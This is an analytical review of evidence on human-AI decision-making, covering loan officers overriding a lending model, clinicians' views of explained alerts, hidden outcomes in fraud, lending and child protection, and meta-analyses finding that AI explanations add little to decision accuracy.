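Lending records can put a monetary value on each decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* uses loans that a Chinese financial-technology company made to small businesses in 2024. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI alone made the company's lending decisions. After regulators capped interest rates, the company could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and the AI began rejecting too many of them, so the company hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

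The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and decides. The researchers compared the profit from each loan with the profit they estimate the AI's terms would have produced. On average, officers reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median effect was almost exactly zero, and officers increased profit in 52% of cases. By comparison, the microloan experiments, in which officers with reasons and a large file beat the AI, look like a favourable case.

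Results varied widely around the averages, and the records show why. Soft information associated with better results included the state of the borrower's supply chain, help available from family, and the story behind a lawsuit. Officers did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse on complicated applications, at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner.

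Complexity and fatigue mattered most, together accounting for 38% of the explanatory power in the researchers' analysis, compared with 14% for personal ties and targets and 10% for soft information. Each effect was small. Fatigue, for example, shifted an officer's contribution by about a twentieth of its usual spread. In July 2024 the company began judging officers explicitly on defaults as well as the number of loans. After that, soft information became more valuable and most of the harmful effects of personal ties and targets shrank, but complexity and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers were trying to think harder.

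None of the experiments described so far could have detected the effect of a Friday deadline. The deadline matters for explanations because a list of reasons gives officers more to read when they have little time left. The list might save a tired officer from searching a long file, or the officer might skip it. The company's records can't show which happens, because the study didn't compare officers who were given reasons with officers who weren't, but they suggest testing explanations at the end of a shift as well as at the start.

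The model's reasons couldn't have supplied the soft information. This information helped most when officers approved loans the AI would have refused, which made up 61% of the loans they approved.

### What clinicians expect from reasons in alerts

Records can't show why someone ignored an explanation, so researchers also interview people. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care in 2024. The researchers showed them a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three factors that contributed most.

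The clinicians valued explanations most for complicated or unfamiliar cases. One senior nurse said of junior staff, "They're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first and matter less as people get to know a tool. If so, a short trial could overstate how much attention explanations will get after a year.

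However, that conclusion is a forecast, because none of the 14 had used an AI-driven decision-support tool. Eleven had used other decision-support tools, and three had used no computerised tool at all. They could not say from experience whether people grow tired of the reasons given with AI alerts.

The interviews also included a small test of the disagreement problem, in which two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert about one patient. One method's top factor matched the vital sign that later set off the alarm, and none of the other method's factors did. The clinicians weren't much troubled by such differences as long as the alert was accurate. This is reasonable when they already know the alert is accurate, but on a ward nobody knows that yet, and a reason that doesn't fit the patient may be the only hint that the alert is false.

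Short consultations will limit how much explanations can do, whatever clinicians think of them. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study from China, notes that a triage nurse has three to five minutes to take in a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. An explanation that takes 30 seconds to read would take up at least a tenth of that time.

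### Outcomes that nobody sees

Records have a defect that more data won't cure. A decision often determines whether anyone will learn if it was right.

| Decision | Outcome that becomes known | Outcome that usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud review | Approved payments: the cardholder may report fraud | Blocked payments: whether the customer was honest |
| Lending | Loans granted: repaid or not | Applications refused: whether the borrower would have repaid |
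| Child-protection hotline | Calls investigated: whether the family needed services | Calls not investigated: whether the child came to harm |
| Emergency triage | Nearly every patient: admission, surgery, intensive care | How the patient would have done at another level |

This can make explanations look better than they are. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a loan and, as before, the lender earns €500 on each repaid loan and loses €5,000 on each default. With the score alone, officers approve 700 applicants, of whom 40 default. The lender then adds narratives that make officers more cautious, as GPT-4's rationales did with the screeners of health projects. Officers now approve 500, of whom 25 default.

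The lender is €17,500 worse off, even though the default rate has fallen from 5.7% to 5.0%. It saves €75,000 on defaults but gives up €92,500 in earnings, because the officers have also turned away 185 people who would have repaid. None of these 185 refusals is recorded as a mistake, and a manager who looks only at the default rate will call the narratives a success.

The small-business study has the same gap, because it covers only approved loans. If an officer refuses five loans that the AI would have granted, and each would have lost €20,000, the study doesn't count the €100,000 saved. It also doesn't count the income lost when an officer refuses excellent borrowers. The average loss of 0.5% could therefore make the officers' decisions look worse or better than they were.

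In Allegheny County, the share of investigated calls that led the agency to open a case for the family rose from 18% to 21% after the tool arrived, and the share connected to a case already open rose from 19% to 23%. Staff investigated about the same proportion of calls as before, so these increases probably mean that they found more families in need. The figures don't directly cover the children whose calls staff did not investigate. The decision to open a case is also another official's judgement, which may differ from what happened to the child.

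*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county, where teams of social workers could consult a risk score for some reported families but not others. The researchers linked the children to statewide hospital records, which include children whom nobody investigated. Where teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, although the teams investigated the same share of families. Black children with low scores also faced fewer investigations, with no clear rise in harm to them.

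Teams with access to the score investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams without it, so the gain didn't come from following the score. Their notes suggest that with the score they no longer had to dig through a family's history, and so talked more about what had changed at home. This may be why so few decisions in the Douglas County transcripts visibly depended on a score, since a score can change what people discuss without anyone saying that it changed their mind. But the Colorado trial compared a score with no score, so it doesn't show whether adding explanations would have directed attention even better or pulled it back to the history.

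Where no outside records exist, an organisation can collect some of the missing outcomes itself. A bank can phone a random sample of the customers whose payments it blocked. A child-protection agency can visit a random sample of the families it would have left alone. A lender has the hardest task, since it would have to grant a few hundred loans it would normally refuse and accept the losses. If only half the reviewers saw reasons, the organisation could also compare the two groups' samples to learn whether the reasons were causing wrongful refusals.

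## Reviews that pool many studies

An experiment with 20 or 50 people per group can easily miss a small effect of explanations, or find a large one by chance. Meta-analyses reduce this problem by averaging the results of many experiments and giving more weight to the precise ones. On average, explanations seem to improve very little on what people achieve with the AI's recommendation alone. But the averages cover very different tasks and can hide gains and losses that cancel out.

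Researchers combine results measured on different scales by converting each one to an effect size. They take the difference between two groups' average scores and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If explanations raise analysts' average accuracy from 70% to 75%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the effect size is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

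The same gain in accuracy can produce different effect sizes, because scores vary more on short tests. Suppose everyone has a true accuracy of 70%. Chance alone would then give scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on a 20-case test and 6.5 on a 50-case test. A gain of two percentage points would be an effect size of 0.2 on the short test and 0.3 on the long one.

### People and AI against the better of the two

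*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review compares each joint result with whichever of the two did better alone, so a positive effect means the combination outperformed both, which is called complementarity.

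Suppose analysts get 70% of cases right, the model gets 80%, and together they get 78%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect size is +0.8 compared with the analysts alone and −0.2 compared with the model alone. The pooled effect sizes were similar, at +0.64 compared with people alone and −0.23 compared with whichever did better alone, the people or the model (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

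The second figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, with an effect of +0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. About two-thirds of the effect sizes came from tasks where the AI was better. If the split had been even, a simple average would have been close to zero (−0.04).

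Explanations made almost no difference to how well people and AI performed together. Compared with the better of people alone or AI alone, the effect of combining them was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Compared with people alone, it was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

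The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. The analysis compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check.

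*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later meta-analysis of generative AI, used AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (pooled effect +0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35), although only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone.

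This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But people working alone had no AI recommendation, so the result doesn't show that adding an explanation is better than giving a recommendation by itself. On decision tasks, the AI usually outperformed people, so explanations could produce the same association merely by persuading people to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues describe the finding as exploratory.

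### Explained against unexplained AI

Two other meta-analyses pool experiments that compared AI with and without explanations, which is much closer to comparing explained scores with scores alone. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found only nine suitable articles. The pooled effect across eleven comparisons was 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. They also estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so a bank could not have predicted from this whether adding explanations would help or harm.

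Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, tripled the number of articles to 27, with 7,706 participants. The pooled effect was 0.09 standard deviations, and the interval of 0.01 to 0.16 just excludes zero. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, that is about nine more correct decisions per 1,000.

| Meta-analysis | Against people alone | Against AI without explanations | Against the better of people and AI |
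|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 | – | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 | – | −0.35 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.07 | – |
| Haag | 0.52 | 0.09 | – |

The size of the reported benefit depends far more on which comparison is used than on which meta-analysis is cited. A vendor could truthfully report that people given AI recommendations with explanations outperform unaided people by about half a standard deviation, although most of that gain probably comes from the recommendation rather than the explanation.

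Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which rises when, for example, researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or drop participants afterwards. The four high-risk experiments showed an effect of 0.28, while the 17 low-risk ones showed an effect of 0.05, which could be due to chance. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

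The meta-analyses also define unexplained AI differently. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the comparison group saw the AI's confidence as well as its recommendation. Schemmer and colleagues classified confidence as a kind of explanation, which left those experiments with no unexplained condition, so they couldn't contribute to the 0.07. Haag classified the same condition as unexplained AI. Haag's choice suits risk scores better, because an analyst who sees a score of 0.62 already has the model's confidence.

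### How opposite effects cancel out

Suppose an explanation always raises accuracy by 8 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 12 points when the AI is wrong. Three research teams test it, each with an AI of different accuracy, and the standard deviation is 10 points in every experiment.

| Share of cases the AI gets right | Net change in accuracy | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +6 points | 0.60 |
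| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | −4 points | −0.40 |
| **Average of the three** | **+0.7 points** | **0.07** |

The average effect is close to zero, even though the explanation changed accuracy substantially in both kinds of case. The average also depends on which AIs the teams chose. Researchers who study overreliance often include extra AI errors so that they have enough to analyse, which lowers the net effect of any explanation that works by persuading people to follow the AI.

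Individual experiments also show gains and losses cancelling out. In a lending task by Jakubik and colleagues, participants overrode fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations when they also saw a predicted outcome for the loan, but they followed more of the right ones too, so accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), AI help with feature-based explanations tended to raise accuracy above the unaided level when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

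None of the four meta-analyses pools results separately for right and wrong advice. Haag also couldn't test whether the effect of explanations depends on the AI's accuracy, because most studies either didn't report the necessary figures or were too alike. A bank would need this information to apply the results to its own review band, where the model is wrong much more often than usual.

One of Haag's checks suggests that the experiments differ less than my invented ones do.

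Leaving out five unusual results of the 68 hardly changed the average (0.10), and most of the remaining variation was small enough to be chance. Some of this consistency was inevitable, since removing outliers always makes results look more consistent. It also doesn't rule out gains and losses cancelling out within each experiment. If most of the AIs were about equally accurate, the cancelling would happen to a similar degree everywhere, and the net effects would look alike.

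Averages can also hide differences between people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 dermatologists, explanations raised the dermatologists' average accuracy by 2.8 points compared with showing them only the AI's prediction. But only 34 improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, though some of those changes will be due to chance.

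### Explanations of medical images

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* looks more encouraging. It covers 51 studies, 34 of which explicitly measured decisions. Explanations had a positive effect in 23 of those 34, mixed effects in six, no effect in four and a negative effect in one.

These figures count studies without averaging the size of their effects, and some studies compared AI with explanations to no AI at all. For example, the researchers count the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons as positive, although the AI's prediction alone produced most of the gain.

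Most of the studies were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians. The largest had 118 participants, but they weren't experts. Only eight studies had a low risk of bias. In the only study that tested explanations during live care, emergency physicians didn't change their diagnoses when they received AI predictions with heat maps.

The review's results differ by type of explanation. Thirty-seven studies used attributions, such as heat maps. These often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Several studies linked example-based explanations, including counterfactuals, with improvements in both opinions and decisions. Several studies also found this link for explanations based on medical concepts that clinicians recognise.

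Haag found no such advantage. The pooled effects were 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences could be due to chance. Haag's evidence is stronger on the general question, because every comparison was with AI that gave no explanation. Examples might still work better for images, since a doctor can compare two scans more directly than a loan officer can compare two borrowers. The 118-person study favoured counterfactuals on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those measures don't establish that decisions improved.

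Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found protection used designs meant to make clinicians think more carefully, and one of these designs presented contrasting arguments. One of the two studies that found harm was by Bergomi and colleagues, whose experiment had no comparison group without explanations.

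### Reviews of trust

Trust has to be considered separately from decision quality, because a clinician can trust an AI more and make worse decisions. In the imaging review, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust found that explanations increased it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) summarises a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues that found mixed effects. Clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations could raise clinicians' trust, while confusing or demanding ones could have no effect or lower it.

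These results may be useful to a hospital that wants staff to adopt a tool, but they don't show whether the added trust is deserved. In the imaging review, 20 of 22 studies found that clinicians considered explanations useful in practice. Results were far less favourable in the six tests of whether explanations protect against mistakes.

### How few participants were professionals

Participants in the studies Haag pooled identified wild bees, dog breeds, rotten strawberries and edible mushrooms, or predicted whether strangers would repay loans. The clearest example of professionals doing something like their own work is one study in which people with medical backgrounds diagnosed neurological disorders. The 0.09 estimate therefore applies mainly to lay people doing unfamiliar tasks.

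Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review includes more experts, but the number is unclear. Their table attributes 235 of the 370 effect sizes to experts and 164 to crowdworkers. Those figures total 399, so the table probably swaps the labels for experts and non-experts, which would leave 135 effect sizes for experts. Even experts may be working with unfamiliar cases and screens in an experiment.

Haag's pool lacks the experiments most relevant to a fraud desk or hospital. It omits Jabbour and colleagues' trial of biased AI, in which heat maps gave clinicians little protection, and Senoner and colleagues' experiments, in which heat maps helped factory workers and radiologists. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions. That rule avoids mixing the effects of explanations with those of practice, but it excludes Amarasinghe and colleagues' study of three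 fraud analysts. It would also exclude most similar studies, because few organisations have enough specialists to fill separate groups.
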